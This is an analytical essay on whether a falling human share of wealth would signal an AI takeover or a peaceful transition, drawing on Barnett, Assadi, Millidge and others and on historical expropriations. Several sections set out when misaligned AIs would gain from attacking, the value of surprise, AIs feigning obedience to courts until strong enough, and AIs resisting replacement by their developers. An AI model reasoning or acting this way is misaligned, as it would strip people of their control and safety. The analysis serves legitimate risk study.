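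When Barnett argues that trade beats war, he is in effect claiming that B is high and that even an easy war brings losses. He complained that Carlsmith's essay missed this point. The inequality can include it, but can't be used to determine whether trade would be worth more to the AI than war. Gradual disempowerment could change the answer, because automated armies and government offices would make a takeover more likely to succeed.

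### An advantage that won't last

Misaligned AIs might have little time to get rich by trading, because they would lose their advantage once people had reliable AIs that could invest just as well. One of Barnett's critics pointed out that powerful AI could greatly speed up the research needed to build reliable AIs.

In the earlier example, AIs start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows 20 percentage points a year faster than human wealth. If people build reliable AIs after five years and the growth rates then become equal, the AIs' share stops rising at 2.7%. An AI coalition that cared only about its share would do better to attack if it had more than about a 3% chance of taking everything, even if failure meant losing all its wealth. A coalition content with 2.7% of a very rich world would need much better odds.

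In that case, the human-owned share would fall from 99% to a little over 97% in five years, and then suddenly to almost nothing. Any successful attack would probably depend on surprise, which is hard to combine with long negotiations about sharing power. An AI that expected a newer model to replace it would also be under pressure to act soon, even if people never learned to build reliable AIs.

Barnett doubts that misaligned AIs would unite against humans. This is only a partial answer, because the argument requires just some of them to form a group that is strong enough to win and whose members face the same deadline. Competition could make such a group harder to form, since any member might gain by warning the intended victims.

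### The confiscation dilemma

A rapid but lawful transfer of wealth could itself lead to war. If AIs gained over 95% of all capital within a few years but couldn't vote, their fear of confiscation would give them a reason to attack first, and people who expected an attack would have a reason to confiscate the capital sooner.

For AIs to go from 1% to 95% of wealth in five years, their wealth would have to multiply by about 4.5 each year relative to human wealth. At the 20-point growth gap used above, the same change would take about 38 years, which would give legislatures much more time to adapt.

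An invented example shows how the fear of confiscation could lead to an attack. Suppose AIs own 95% of all wealth and believe there is a probability c that humans will take all of it. A successful attack would give them everything and a failed one would leave them with nothing. Ignoring any damage from the war, attacking gives them more on average if

p > 0.95(1 − c)

They need a chance of success above 95% if they are sure nobody will confiscate their wealth, but only above 47.5% if they think there is a 50% chance of confiscation.

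The humans in this example own only 5%. If they cared only about wealth, any attempt at confiscation with more than a 5% chance of success would make them richer on average, though the risk of being killed might deter them. Barnett argues that a small human share would leave AIs with little reason to attack. But it would also give people more to gain from confiscation, and so give AIs more to fear.

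A popular backlash of the kind Jedlička expects could have the same effect. If it came early, it might stop AIs from acquiring so much wealth. If it came after they had acquired 95%, it would raise their estimate of c.

Giving AIs political rights could reassure them, but it would take power from human voters just when they had lost most of the world's wealth. One of Barnett's critics thought this would probably require an abrupt deal, which might not last. Barnett was more optimistic that existing institutions could adapt. Even so, a later legislature could break an earlier one's promises, so AIs might ask for some control over the police or army as a guarantee. People would then have to trust the AIs not to use it.

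### Ruin within the law

People could also lose almost everything even if no one attacks them or breaks the law. Duvenaud expects life to be good at first, with cheap goods and luxury apartments for people who no longer work. The danger comes later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce. A family's acre might then support millions of artificial minds, and many people, or AIs, might consider it selfish to keep the land for a few humans.

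Suppose AIs want farmland for solar panels and offer farmers ten times what the land could earn from growing food. Every farmer who sells does so freely and makes a profit. But once enough of them have sold, some people who never owned land can no longer afford food, even though no one has taken anyone's property. This is an example of what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment.

Another of Barnett's critics described a scenario in which AIs bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution, then cover the ocean floor with self-copying fusion-powered factories whose waste heat boils the oceans. Barnett replied that this would be violent and unlawful. The critic then replaced the bribes with legal lobbying and pointed out that people don't usually call coal companies violent, even though their pollution contributes to floods.

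Dangerous heating could begin long before the oceans boiled. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 30% a year, compounded continuously, it would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in about 14 years. That much extra heat would warm the planet almost as strongly as humanity's whole net effect on the climate so far. After 29 years, energy use would equal all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. This is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because solar power would add much less heat and the economy can grow faster than its energy use.

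Barnett thinks people and AIs would find a compromise that allowed growth without such damage, because the damage would be so unpopular. This is plausible while people can still make trouble for a government that ignores them, but a government that no longer needed its citizens might let the factories run despite the damage.

These outcomes could be peaceful in the narrow sense that nobody used force, and if AIs also obeyed the law, they wouldn't count as a takeover by force, fraud or other unlawful means. But the people who lost their food or a habitable climate might never have agreed to that loss. Barnett's peaceful forecast also includes people living well, so these outcomes would contradict it, as a war would, even if AIs broke no laws.

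## Why the same falling share fits takeover and peace

In the last two scenarios that Growiec and colleagues list, AIs end up owning all or nearly all physical capital. In the dual economy, AIs respect human property but accumulate capital faster than people do, so ζ_K, the AI-owned fraction of physical capital, approaches 1. In the other scenario, AIs disregard human property rights and seize all the capital, so ζ_K jumps to 1. The final value of ζ_K is therefore not enough to tell the two scenarios apart.

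If humans owned 0.1% of all wealth, the people alive then could tell at once whether they were living through peaceful coexistence or a takeover. If total wealth had grown 10,000-fold, humans would be ten times richer than today. If AIs had seized everything and handed back 0.1%, and total wealth hadn't grown, humans would have a thousandth of what they own now.

After a takeover, AIs could set people's incomes at any level, including zero. Growiec and colleagues leave that scenario out of their analysis of taxes and benefits because human policies would no longer matter. They also suggest that a dual economy could lead to a takeover, since two economies on one planet might come into conflict over energy, land or minerals. A takeover could therefore follow decades in which the human share declined peacefully.

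Inequality between people wouldn't reveal the difference either, because in Growiec and colleagues' model it responds in the same way whether foreigners or AIs take the gains. Imagine a country of two people who each earn 50 in wages, while one of them also receives 100 from capital. Their incomes are 150 and 50. If half the capital income goes to outsiders, their incomes become 100 and 50. The country is more equal, though nobody in it has gained and its total income has fallen from 200 to 150. The figures are the same whether the outsider is a foreign investor, a law-abiding AI or a thief. (The effect depends on the wages. If people lived on capital income alone, they would all lose the same fraction and inequality wouldn't change.)

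The aristocracy, Barnett's precedent for a peaceful decline, lost its position violently in some countries and peacefully in many others. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* describes how landed aristocracies, which had dominated most societies, became minor players within 100 to 200 years of industrialisation. This can happen peacefully if newcomers keep capturing part of the new wealth. If new wealth far exceeds the old in each economic generation, and the established owners capture half of it, they hold less than 1% of all wealth after seven generations. According to the essay, the share they capture is usually probably less than half.

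According to the same essay, many descendants of those aristocrats probably live no worse as a result. But they remained citizens who could take jobs and marry into industrial families. People who lost their wealth to AIs might have none of these advantages.

The speed of a fall in the human share could mislead, though it may be a better clue to a takeover than the fall's size. If a parliament freed AIs that companies had owned as property, the companies would immediately lose value and AI wealth would jump, without any violence. By contrast, AIs that extorted 1% of human wealth every year would take about 70 years to halve it.

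### Owning a lot and being safe

The table below combines high and low human ownership, measured by legal title, with secure and insecure lives. People count as secure if they can rely on food, shelter and legal protection, and if nobody can take these away at will.

| | People are secure | People are insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Humans own nearly everything | Every citizen holds shares in AI companies and can't sell them. The dividends pay for a good life, and voters can still change the law and dismiss the AI managers. | Humans hold title to 98% of all wealth, but AIs run every company, power grid and ministry. Nobody can replace them, and dividends arrive only while the AIs choose to pay them. |
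| Humans own very little | AIs own 99% of a vastly larger economy. People live well on the other 1%, and the governments they elect still control the courts and police. | AIs have seized the farms, factories and power stations, and people live on whatever the AIs give them. |

Humans could lose all control while still owning nearly everything, without anyone noticing. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that investors today can usually do little more than prevent the worst abuses by managers, and that with AI managers, people could permanently lose control long before they lost legal ownership of anything.

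Even without an AI takeover, most people could become insecure if a few families owned all the capital. Trammell and Ho warn that people with little savings when AI takes their jobs could be unable to support themselves. Governments could afford to keep them comfortable, but *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that governments would no longer have an incentive to do so.

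Humans can be secure while owning little of the economy only if their political power outlasts their economic power. According to *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, this is likely on Earth for some time, because states have been growing stronger and welfare systems more generous. But AIs could use their wealth to buy influence over the same governments.

People who owned 98% of everything but controlled none of it might be safer if they gave up most of their property in exchange for guarantees they could enforce, even though their share of the economy would fall sharply.

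### What a decline would be evidence for

Bayes' rule shows how much an observed decline should change someone's mind. It multiplies the starting probability of each possible future by the probability of seeing the decline in that future, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a forecaster considers three futures equally likely: humans keep ownership, their share declines peacefully, or AIs take over. The chance of observing a decline is 0.1 if humans keep ownership, because measurements can be wrong and dips can reverse. It is 0.9 in a peaceful decline and 0.95 in a takeover. The forecaster then observes a decline.

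| Future | Starting probability | Chance of an observed decline | Probability after a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans keep ownership | 33% | 0.1 | 5% |
| Peaceful decline | 33% | 0.9 | 46% |
| Takeover | 33% | 0.95 | 49% |

A fall in the share of the economy owned by biological humans would be strong evidence against the view that humans will keep almost all of it. It would barely help distinguish takeover from peaceful coexistence, because the share is almost equally likely to fall in either case. A forecaster who initially thought peaceful decline four times as likely as takeover would still think it 3.8 times as likely after seeing the share fall.

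A steady share is less reassuring than it might seem. With the same numbers, seeing no decline would cut the probability of takeover to about 5%, but the figure of 0.95 includes declines that people notice only after AIs have taken over, too late to act on them.

Suppose instead that half of all takeovers would happen without any earlier decline. The chance of a warning decline before a takeover is then only 0.475. If the share holds steady, the probability of takeover rises slightly from its starting value, to about 34%, because a steady share is mostly evidence against peaceful decline. If the share falls, peace becomes almost twice as likely as takeover. The same observation can therefore be evidence for either future, depending on whether a decline usually comes before a takeover.

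*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives a theoretical example of an abrupt change, though in the share of AIs that stay aligned with people rather than the share of wealth that people own. AIs in its model can recover from setbacks with human help or on their own. If they can develop the ability to recover alone without giving up other resources, the aligned share declines gradually as that ability improves. If they have to give up resources to develop it, competition at first favours AIs that rely on people. Once developing the ability becomes worthwhile, the aligned share drops abruptly to zero. Someone watching only that share might get little warning. Human ownership could behave similarly if AIs gained nothing by seizing property until they were strong enough to keep it.

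### What separates peace from takeover

Forecasters would learn more by asking how much people consume, who controls essential resources, whether people agreed to the change and could reverse it, whether anyone used force, and whether the legal system survived. Humans own 1% of all wealth in each of these four invented futures.

| | Lawful retirement | Seizure by generous AIs | AIs buy up the farmland | Dependence on automation |
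|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human consumption | rises | rises | falls for many | rises |
| Consent | yes | no | only from sellers | yes, at first |
| Continuity of law | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Use of force | no | yes | no | no |
| People can reverse course | yes | no | doubtful | no |
| People control essential resources | enough to live on | no | no | no |

Consumption is the easiest of these to measure, but it would not reveal a seizure by AIs that treated people generously. The measure also has to include the right goods. If food becomes unaffordable while entertainment becomes almost free, average consumption could rise even as people go hungry.

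Barnett's moral objection is mainly to AIs suddenly seizing power by unlawful or violent means against society's wishes. He has far fewer objections if they gain it gradually through legal rights and voluntary trade. By this standard, the generous seizure is wrong, but the farmland purchases are not necessarily wrong, though Barnett says mass destitution would be bad whoever caused it.

The column on dependence follows a scenario in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Automated builders and farms make houses and food cheaper, several governments redistribute the gains, and people see little reason to revolt. Countries sign agreements to limit automation, but those that comply lose markets to those that cheat. By the time the danger is obvious, switching off the automated systems would cause immediate collapse.

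Consent is hard to judge in such a world. A country's voters might freely approve more automation at every election to avoid falling behind their neighbours. Yet few of them might have chosen the final result, and their children would inherit it without having voted.

Control of essential resources can matter more than the size of a holding. People who own 1% of all wealth, including their farms, water supply and power stations, might be much safer than people who own 20% in AI-company shares. One of Barnett's critics imagines AIs outcompeting people fairly and acquiring the rights to all the water. A pension fund full of technology shares would then help people only as long as the AIs were willing to sell them water.

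Evidence of this kind could distinguish takeover from peaceful decline, which a falling share leaves almost equally likely. In the illustrative example, suppose courts still enforce judgments against powerful AIs. Assume the chance of this is 0.9 if humans keep ownership, 0.8 in a peaceful decline and 0.2 in a takeover, whether or not the share has fallen. Given both the falling share and the courts' continued enforcement, the probability is 72% for peaceful decline and 19% for takeover. If the courts had stopped enforcing such judgments, the probability of takeover would be 80%.

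AIs planning a takeover would have good reason to obey the courts until they were strong enough to ignore them. If the chance of obedience before a takeover is 0.7 instead of 0.2, the final probabilities are 49% for peaceful decline and 45% for takeover, so the court evidence is of little use in distinguishing them. Reversibility is harder to fake, because a government could shut down part of an automated power grid for a week and see whether people could run it. This would be only a partial test, since AIs might cooperate with a drill but resist a permanent shutdown.

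### Power over people and the power to act

The philosopher Bales (2024) explains in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* why AIs could become powerful without making people powerless. Power over someone is roughly the ability to make them do things they wouldn't otherwise do. It can be legitimate, as when a basketball coach runs a team with the players' consent. Bales calls the illegitimate kind domination. Power to achieve one's own ends is instead the capacity to do a wide range of things, including finding food and shelter, forming friendships and building a good life.

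Domination always has a victim, but one person can gain the power to achieve things without reducing anyone else's. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich while her patients become healthier, and all of them can then do more than before.

The human-owned share doesn't show this difference, because it has to fall whenever the AI share rises, even if people can do more than ever before.

AIs could still weaken people by acquiring resources that people need. Bales thinks how much they did so would depend on how broad and long-term their goals were. An AI that has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute needs few resources, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no time limit, can always use more. Many AIs with modest needs could also cause a shortage together.

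AIs might want power over people in order to use their labour or stop them from interfering. Bales argues that this motive applies only to AIs in a middle range of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. Weaker AIs couldn't control people, while much stronger AIs would gain little from human labour and have little to fear from human anger. Even within that range, trade might take fewer resources than force. But AIs that neither needed nor feared people might still want their land, so people wouldn't necessarily be safe from them.

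In one of Bales's examples, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and AIs use the rest of the Milky Way. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so the human-owned share would be close to zero if wealth roughly followed resources. People could still run a flourishing civilisation. The AIs might leave them alone because they cared slightly about human welfare, or because humans had weapons that made an attack on Earth too risky. Bales nevertheless describes them as largely disenfranchised, since they have no say in the broad course of civilisation beyond their own planet.

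AIs could also dominate humans in a peaceful world without ever using their power over them. Some philosophers hold that a master who never gives an order still dominates a slave, because he could give one whenever he liked. Bales finds this form of domination plausible if very capable AIs become numerous and control the main military and economic systems. In a discussion of AI forecasting, one commenter proposed judging whether AIs are in control by whether they could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. By that test, AIs might be in control even of a society where humans live as comfortable, well-treated pensioners.

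### Is the share still worth forecasting?

If the human-owned share could fall in the same way whether humans live comfortably or are conquered, it may seem to leave out what most people would want to know. Barnett raised a similar objection to Dung's *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, which argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Barnett complained that "disempowerment" could mean that humans receive under 1% of world income but live well, or that AIs keep them in perpetual poverty and oppression. An argument that some kind of disempowerment is likely could therefore leave readers believing that the terrible kind is likely.

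Dung agreed that the term could have been clearer and said he mainly meant oppression or extinction. He thought the ambiguity affected only the premise that AIs with the wrong goals would try to disempower humanity. Someone who expects AIs to compromise with people should consider a small but comfortable human share much more likely than oppression.

The objection applies even more strongly to the human-owned share, and optimists can make the same mistake. Evidence that the share could fall peacefully doesn't show that a fall would be harmless. Anyone who uses the forecast to predict how people will live has to add assumptions about the AIs' behaviour and people's political power, and the prediction will depend mostly on those assumptions.

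The forecast helps identify where opponents disagree. Barnett and *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* both expect AIs to acquire most of the world's resources, but the paper doubts that humans would survive for long afterwards. Since both predict the decline, evidence that it is happening can't show which side is right. They would do better to argue about whether the law would remain in force and whether people could reverse course.

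Even a neutral question may produce only limited agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports on a 2023 study of 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical of the danger. By the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic 0.12%. The organisers also asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, which they noted participants wouldn't necessarily see as bad. The median answers were 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

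The typical member of each group therefore expected displacement eventually, but the groups disagreed by four centuries about when. The question concerned power rather than ownership, and it was so neutral that one reader complained it would count a world in which people deferred to AI advisers who served them well. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that near-term economic effects were not strong cruxes, meaning that learning about them would do little to change either group's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. This fits the Bayesian example, in which a fall in the human-owned share hardly changes the relative odds of peace and takeover.

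Some disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same detailed forecast. A commenter on the study listed several futures that would count as existential catastrophes. In one, AIs receive legal rights, compete peacefully, respect the clearest property rights and eventually acquire most of the world's power and resources through their work, and no one slaughters humans. Barnett hopes for something very similar. The commenter considers this outcome a catastrophe because humanity loses control of its long-term future, whereas Barnett thinks people can give up that control willingly and still have a good future.

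## Whether owners who no longer work or fight can keep their property

Barnett and his critics both imagine people who own property but do no work that anyone needs and have no army that could protect them. These people would keep their property only if the AIs around them had a reason not to take it.

### Fear of setting a precedent

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs that held property would respect human property to protect their own. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, the company that published Barnett and colleagues' essay on full automation, so he has a stake in the question.

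Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it all, and they could win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would then fear losing their own property. People who expect to lose what they earn stop working and investing, so even those who kept their property would find less to buy.

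Like Barnett, Assadi expects newer models to eventually make every AI obsolete. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, A, B and C, from least to most capable. If they set a precedent that owners who are no longer useful lose their property, the A models will be the next to lose theirs, and the B models can foresee the same happening to them.

Assadi calls secure property a focal point, an arrangement people follow because they expect everyone else to. AIs could follow it without liking humans or sharing their values. He points out that hunter-gatherers usually had to share their kills, and sometimes murdered skilled hunters who refused, so respect for property isn't an instinct that only humans could have.

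How afraid would the AIs need to be? Let s be the human-owned share of wealth, and suppose the AIs would divide human property in proportion to what they already own. Each AI's wealth would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s). If the precedent adds a probability δ (delta) that the AI later loses everything, the seizure raises its expected wealth only if

(1 − δ)/(1 − s) > 1, or δ < s

If humans own half of all wealth, an AI that cares only about expected wealth will refrain from seizing their property only if it thinks doing so adds more than a 50% risk of losing its own. If humans own 2%, an added risk of just over 2% is enough to deter it. Fear of setting a precedent therefore protects humans best once their share is already small, and it doesn't protect them at all from an AI that never expects to become obsolete.

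### Could AIs rob only the useless?

Daniel Filan, host of the AI risk podcast AXRP, pressed this point in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Property rights are valuable because they encourage productive people to work, invest and cooperate. If humans produce nothing, protecting their property doesn't serve that purpose. AIs could rob humans while still respecting the property of every AI that did some work.

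Assadi answered that any AI might itself end up without work, and that a rule that those who don't work don't eat is bad for anyone who plans to retire. Even if engineers ran out of improvements to make, changing fashions and new ways of organising companies might put older AIs out of work, though he called this speculative.

Filan suggested that AIs might avoid obsolescence through upgrades. Engineers can design an AI to be easy to improve, but the human brain didn't evolve to be. Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded too, perhaps as emulations. That might keep those people from becoming obsolete, but emulations aren't biological humans, so the share owned by biological humans would still fall.

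Filan then imagined an economy in which humans do nothing, lesser AIs make up 40% of the workforce, and the best possible AIs make up the other 60% and so have no successors to fear. Assadi thought that if the best AIs robbed humans, the lesser AIs might go on strike or demand higher pay. But Filan said the best AIs would have a temptation that human conquerors never had, to take over the lesser AIs' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Assadi replied that the lesser AIs could wreck their own data centres first, and that small, cheap models might always be better suited to simple, repetitive jobs. They agreed that how well anyone could protect the computers was an open question.

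In this version, people's safety depends on the lesser AIs treating an attack on humans as a threat to themselves. The best AIs could try to reassure the lesser ones by offering them a share of the property taken from humans.

AIs could also draw the line between themselves and humans. Assadi doubts that this division would lead to war, since most natural divisions between groups never do. He thinks denying AIs all rights would make the division more dangerous by giving every AI the same grievance. He cites Haiti, where former slaves won independence and their ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the French in 1804.

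### Could AIs coordinate too well to need property?

If AIs could coordinate perfectly, they wouldn't need property rights to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi thinks they will coordinate better than people do but not perfectly, because even rational parties hide information and have trouble binding themselves to promises. AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one of them could hide a flaw in it.

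Filan worried that AIs might regard people as people regard ants. Assadi, drawing on the researcher Katja Grace, answered that people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer. If ants could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. A man selling ice cream on a beach can't understand how Amazon runs its business, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart, because both are part of the same legal system. Filan thought this showed that very few differences in ability prevent cooperation, but that it didn't rule out AIs developing one that does.

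The treatment of animals is also a rough test of whether fear of setting a precedent changes behaviour. People who expect powerful AI have a reason to treat weaker creatures well, in case AIs follow their example. On AXRP, Filan guessed that people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than the general public, but that most of them still eat meat. Assadi replied that pigs don't respect anyone else's right to life, and that most people have never thought about the connection, whereas AIs will always know that newer AIs are coming. Both differences matter, but the precedent still seems to have had little effect on the people who understand it best.

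Filan also feared that one AI's theft would lead to more, since the other AIs would have less reason to hold back. Even a 0.5% chance of each AI stealing would add up across many AIs, as in Caplan's calculation for generations of ems. Assadi hoped AIs would police each other.

Assadi put the risk of an outcome such as extinction or enslavement at around 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the risk that remains with property rights comes from a single AI that quickly surpasses everyone else and so has no one to fear. He also expects AIs to own most property eventually, with or without his proposal, because they will earn more than people and invest the money.

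### A peace that depends on human work

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AIs to have property rights, but for a different reason. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* starts from current law, under which companies own their AIs. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would want to replace it with one that shares 80%, so the AI has a reason to resist, and the company has a reason to act first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace to mutual attack.

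Salib and Goldstein propose many small contracts between people and AIs rather than a peace treaty, which couldn't be enforced after a serious breach because nobody would be left to sue. People might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer drug, for example. Each trade benefits both sides, and the prospect of many more makes war less attractive. AIs would need the right to make contracts, own property and sue, but probably not the right to vote.

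This works only while people have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein expect human work to stay valuable for longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour from research, and a repair would take it one hour or take a person ten. Paying the person $20 an hour costs $200, which leaves the AI $800 better off than doing the repair itself. But if anyone can run another copy of the AI for $5 an hour, the copy can do the repair for $5, so the person can charge at most 50 cents an hour.

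Assadi doesn't need this assumption, because his argument is meant to hold even when people live entirely on income from property. He also thinks property rights would change what AIs want. A company could recover its training costs only from an AI willing to hand over its wages, so it would try harder to build AIs that shared its goals. Filan objected that a company able to build such AIs wouldn't need property rights for protection. Assadi replied that later generations of AIs might drift from the values of the first.

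The retired humans Barnett describes would trade their property instead of their labor, but owning property protects them less than having a job would. Killing a worker destroys the worker's skills, whereas land is just as useful without its landlord.

### Owning yesterday's capital

People could also lose their share of the economy without any theft. Beren Millidge argues in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that owning nearly all of today's capital doesn't guarantee owning much of the capital that exists later. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital mostly meant farmland. Landowners had the money to build factories and railways, and they controlled the government, but industrialists who had started with much less overtook them. Houses, patents and shares in today's companies may similarly become a small part of all capital.

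An investor could try to avoid this by buying a small piece of everything. Millidge thinks that is hard in a revolution, because most of the growth happens in new companies, while index funds mainly hold established ones. The most successful new companies may also need little outside money. Many early industrialists borrowed enough for one factory or mine and then used their profits to expand, so outsiders had little chance to buy in.

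Existing owners also can't charge newcomers the full value of what the newcomers get from them. A medieval landlord could take almost everything a tenant produced above subsistence, because he knew roughly what each field would yield. A later landlord didn't know how much a factory would earn on the same land, so he charged the market rent and the industrialist kept the rest. AIs that rented computers from people might likewise know much more than the owners about what the computers were worth.

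These losses compound. Suppose that each time total wealth doubles, the original owners get only a fraction k of the new wealth that would keep their share constant. Their share is then multiplied by

(1 + k)/2

If k is 90%, the share falls by 5% with each doubling and halves after about 13.5 doublings. That takes nearly 340 years if wealth doubles every 25 years, but less than 14 years if it doubles every year. Fast growth can therefore make the original owners much richer while causing them to lose their dominance much sooner.

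Millidge would keep humans from losing their share to AIs by not creating AIs that can reproduce, trade and support themselves. His comparison would also be weaker if people had reliable AIs to invest for them, since no eighteenth-century duke could hire a steward who understood steam engines better than any industrialist.

In a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Barnett repeated his more optimistic view that aristocrats lost power as a class without necessarily becoming poorer. Duvenaud disagrees. He told Wiblin that, as far as he understood, English aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms.

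### What happened to earlier owners

| Owners | Who held force | Who did the productive work | What the owners lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| British peers since 1858 | A state that peers once dominated and voters later controlled | Mostly tenants, workers and businessmen | Much of their relative wealth and nearly all their political power |
| French nobles after 1789 | Revolutionary governments | Mostly peasants and townspeople | Privileges, feudal dues, many estates and some lives |
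| Japanese samurai after 1868 | A new government with a conscript army | Mostly peasants, artisans and merchants | Hereditary incomes and rank |
| Russian landlords after 1917 | Peasants and the Bolshevik state | Peasants | All their land |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians after 1803 | British settlers and soldiers | Tasmanians in their own economy, settlers and convicts in the colony | Their land and most of their lives |
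| Cherokees in the 1830s | The United States and Georgia | Cherokee farmers and the people they enslaved | Their homeland and thousands of lives |
| Pensioners today | States that answer to voters, including pensioners | People of working age | Usually little |

The British case has the best evidence. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) uses probate records, which value what people own when they die, to track the wealth of hereditary peers. Their average wealth didn't fall during the farming depression of the late nineteenth century, even relative to other people's wealth. Serious decline began only with the Second World War. From the 1980s, their wealth recovered to Victorian levels, adjusted for inflation, but not relative to other people's.

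In the long run, Barnett is closer to the truth than Duvenaud, although the peers did become poorer for several decades. The timing fits poorly with Millidge's argument, because peers kept their relative wealth through decades of industrial growth. The study also finds that businessmen with new titles started out much richer than the old landed families but eventually lost that advantage, even though they had owned the new kind of capital. It attributes these losses mainly to postwar politics and taxes.

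The records start in 1858, so they could miss an earlier relative decline. They also leave out wealth held in family settlements, along with younger sons and daughters who didn't inherit a title. Still, the British case suggests that owners who lose political power may be at greater risk from taxes than from better investors. Human owners might also be less useful to the state than peers were. Borretti notes in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* that the old aristocracy supplied army officers, but machines could both plan and fight wars.

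French nobles faced a much more hostile state. By 1793, revolutionary governments had abolished their feudal dues without compensation and were confiscating and selling the estates of those who had fled abroad. Many nobles who stayed kept their land, and some who returned under Napoleon recovered estates that hadn't been sold. In 1825, the restored monarchy compensated families for confiscated land but left the land with the buyers, whose ownership it had promised to respect. This counts against Assadi's argument, because it shows that a society can seize one group's property, then restore confidence in property and protect the buyers.

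The samurai are the closest match for owners who are no longer needed to fight. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, notes that the world's most skilled swordsmen became no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. Samurai families had lived on hereditary stipends, which Japan's new government forcibly converted into bonds in 1876. Some samurai rebelled the next year, and the conscript army defeated them. Many others found work as officials, teachers and police officers, but people in an automated economy might not be able to find other work.

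Assadi relies heavily on the example of Russia. Under "war communism", from 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, seized grain and banned private trade. On AXRP, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and the population of the two largest cities by almost 60%. The world war and the civil war caused some of this, but seizing peasants' grain also gave them less reason to grow it.

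But those peasants were productive, and the idle owners, the landlords, never got their estates back. Farming still largely recovered during the 1920s, once the government let peasants sell their surplus. Japan offers stronger evidence that such a seizure need not ruin an economy. After the Second World War, its government made landlords sell most of their rented-out land at prices that inflation soon made trivial, and decades of rapid growth followed. Both cases support Filan's view that a society can protect producers while dispossessing people who live on rent.

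Russian peasants helped to seize the landlords' estates, and from 1929 Stalin's government forced them to give up their own land to collective farms. Assadi's argument correctly identifies the danger that people who help to take others' property will be next to lose their own, but that danger didn't stop the peasants from seizing the estates.

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which total expropriation was in the conquerors' interest. In his account, Tasmanians had been isolated for about 10,000 years, had lost many technologies, and had no central authority to negotiate with the British. Settlers killed many of them, and the colonial government moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died. Their descendants still live in Tasmania and on nearby islands. Assadi thinks humans would be safer than the Tasmanians were because AIs will have developed under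 human property law before the gap in ability becomes so large.

The Cherokees had more of that protection. They had treaties with the United States, modern farms and a written constitution, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. The army drove most of them out in 1838 anyway. Assadi argues that the removal was irrational because it made other tribes less willing to negotiate and worsened later wars. He may be right about those effects, but the United States also gained land, which it kept.

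He prefers Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy of encouraging Native Americans to take up modern farming so that they would need less land. In the interview, he guessed they would have needed perhaps a tenth of what they had. The United States would have acquired the rest through partly forced sales, which he calls economically rational but not necessarily just. Under a similar deal with AIs, humans might avoid a war but still lose 90% of their property.

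Conquerors have often taken much less than they could. Assadi points out that Aztec royalty joined the Spanish nobility and that some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. But the Aztec royals made Mexico easier to govern. The Mongols considered killing the Chinese they had conquered and turning the country into pasture, until an adviser persuaded them to collect taxes instead. Such examples are weak evidence that conquerors would spare people who were of no use to them.

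### Will payments to people who don't produce last?

Pensioners are the most hopeful comparison. They do little paid work and could easily be overpowered, but they usually keep their savings and also receive public pensions. Others have reasons to respect their property: pensioners can vote, younger people love them, and most workers expect to grow old. Assadi's AIs would have only the last kind of reason, because they would expect to become obsolete. Assadi himself puts little weight on the comparison because people have special customs about the old.

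Trammell and Ho describe how payments to unproductive people might last even if the payers feel no affection for them. Other taxpayers are in effect already organised against a rich citizen who cheats on her taxes, because their taxes fund the courts that make her pay. They keep paying because the same courts would punish them too. If losing access to courts and markets would cost a robot owner 20% of her income, she would rather pay a 5% tax, even if the money goes to people she will never need.

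The same reasoning could even work without a government. Trammell and Ho imagine robot owners who cooperate only with others who make a yearly gift to the rest of the population. As far as they know, no one proposes relying on this. A shock could change what the owners expect of one another, or the owners could renegotiate the terms.

Renegotiation may be the greater danger, because the owners could enforce contracts among themselves just as well without supporting anyone else. In the example, each would gain 5% of their income if they all agreed to end that support. A tax-funded basic income has the same weakness once voters can no longer make the state enforce it. In a worst case that Carvalho considers unlikely, machines replace workers and soldiers, leaving political and economic elites with no incentive to support a basic income. He argues that rich countries originally built their welfare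 states to prevent revolution, a threat that automated police could remove.

A promise can outlast the bargaining power that secured it, but not necessarily for long. After independence, India's princes gave up their states in return for yearly payments, which the 1950 constitution guaranteed. By 1971 the princes had nothing left to bargain with, and parliament amended the constitution to end the payments.

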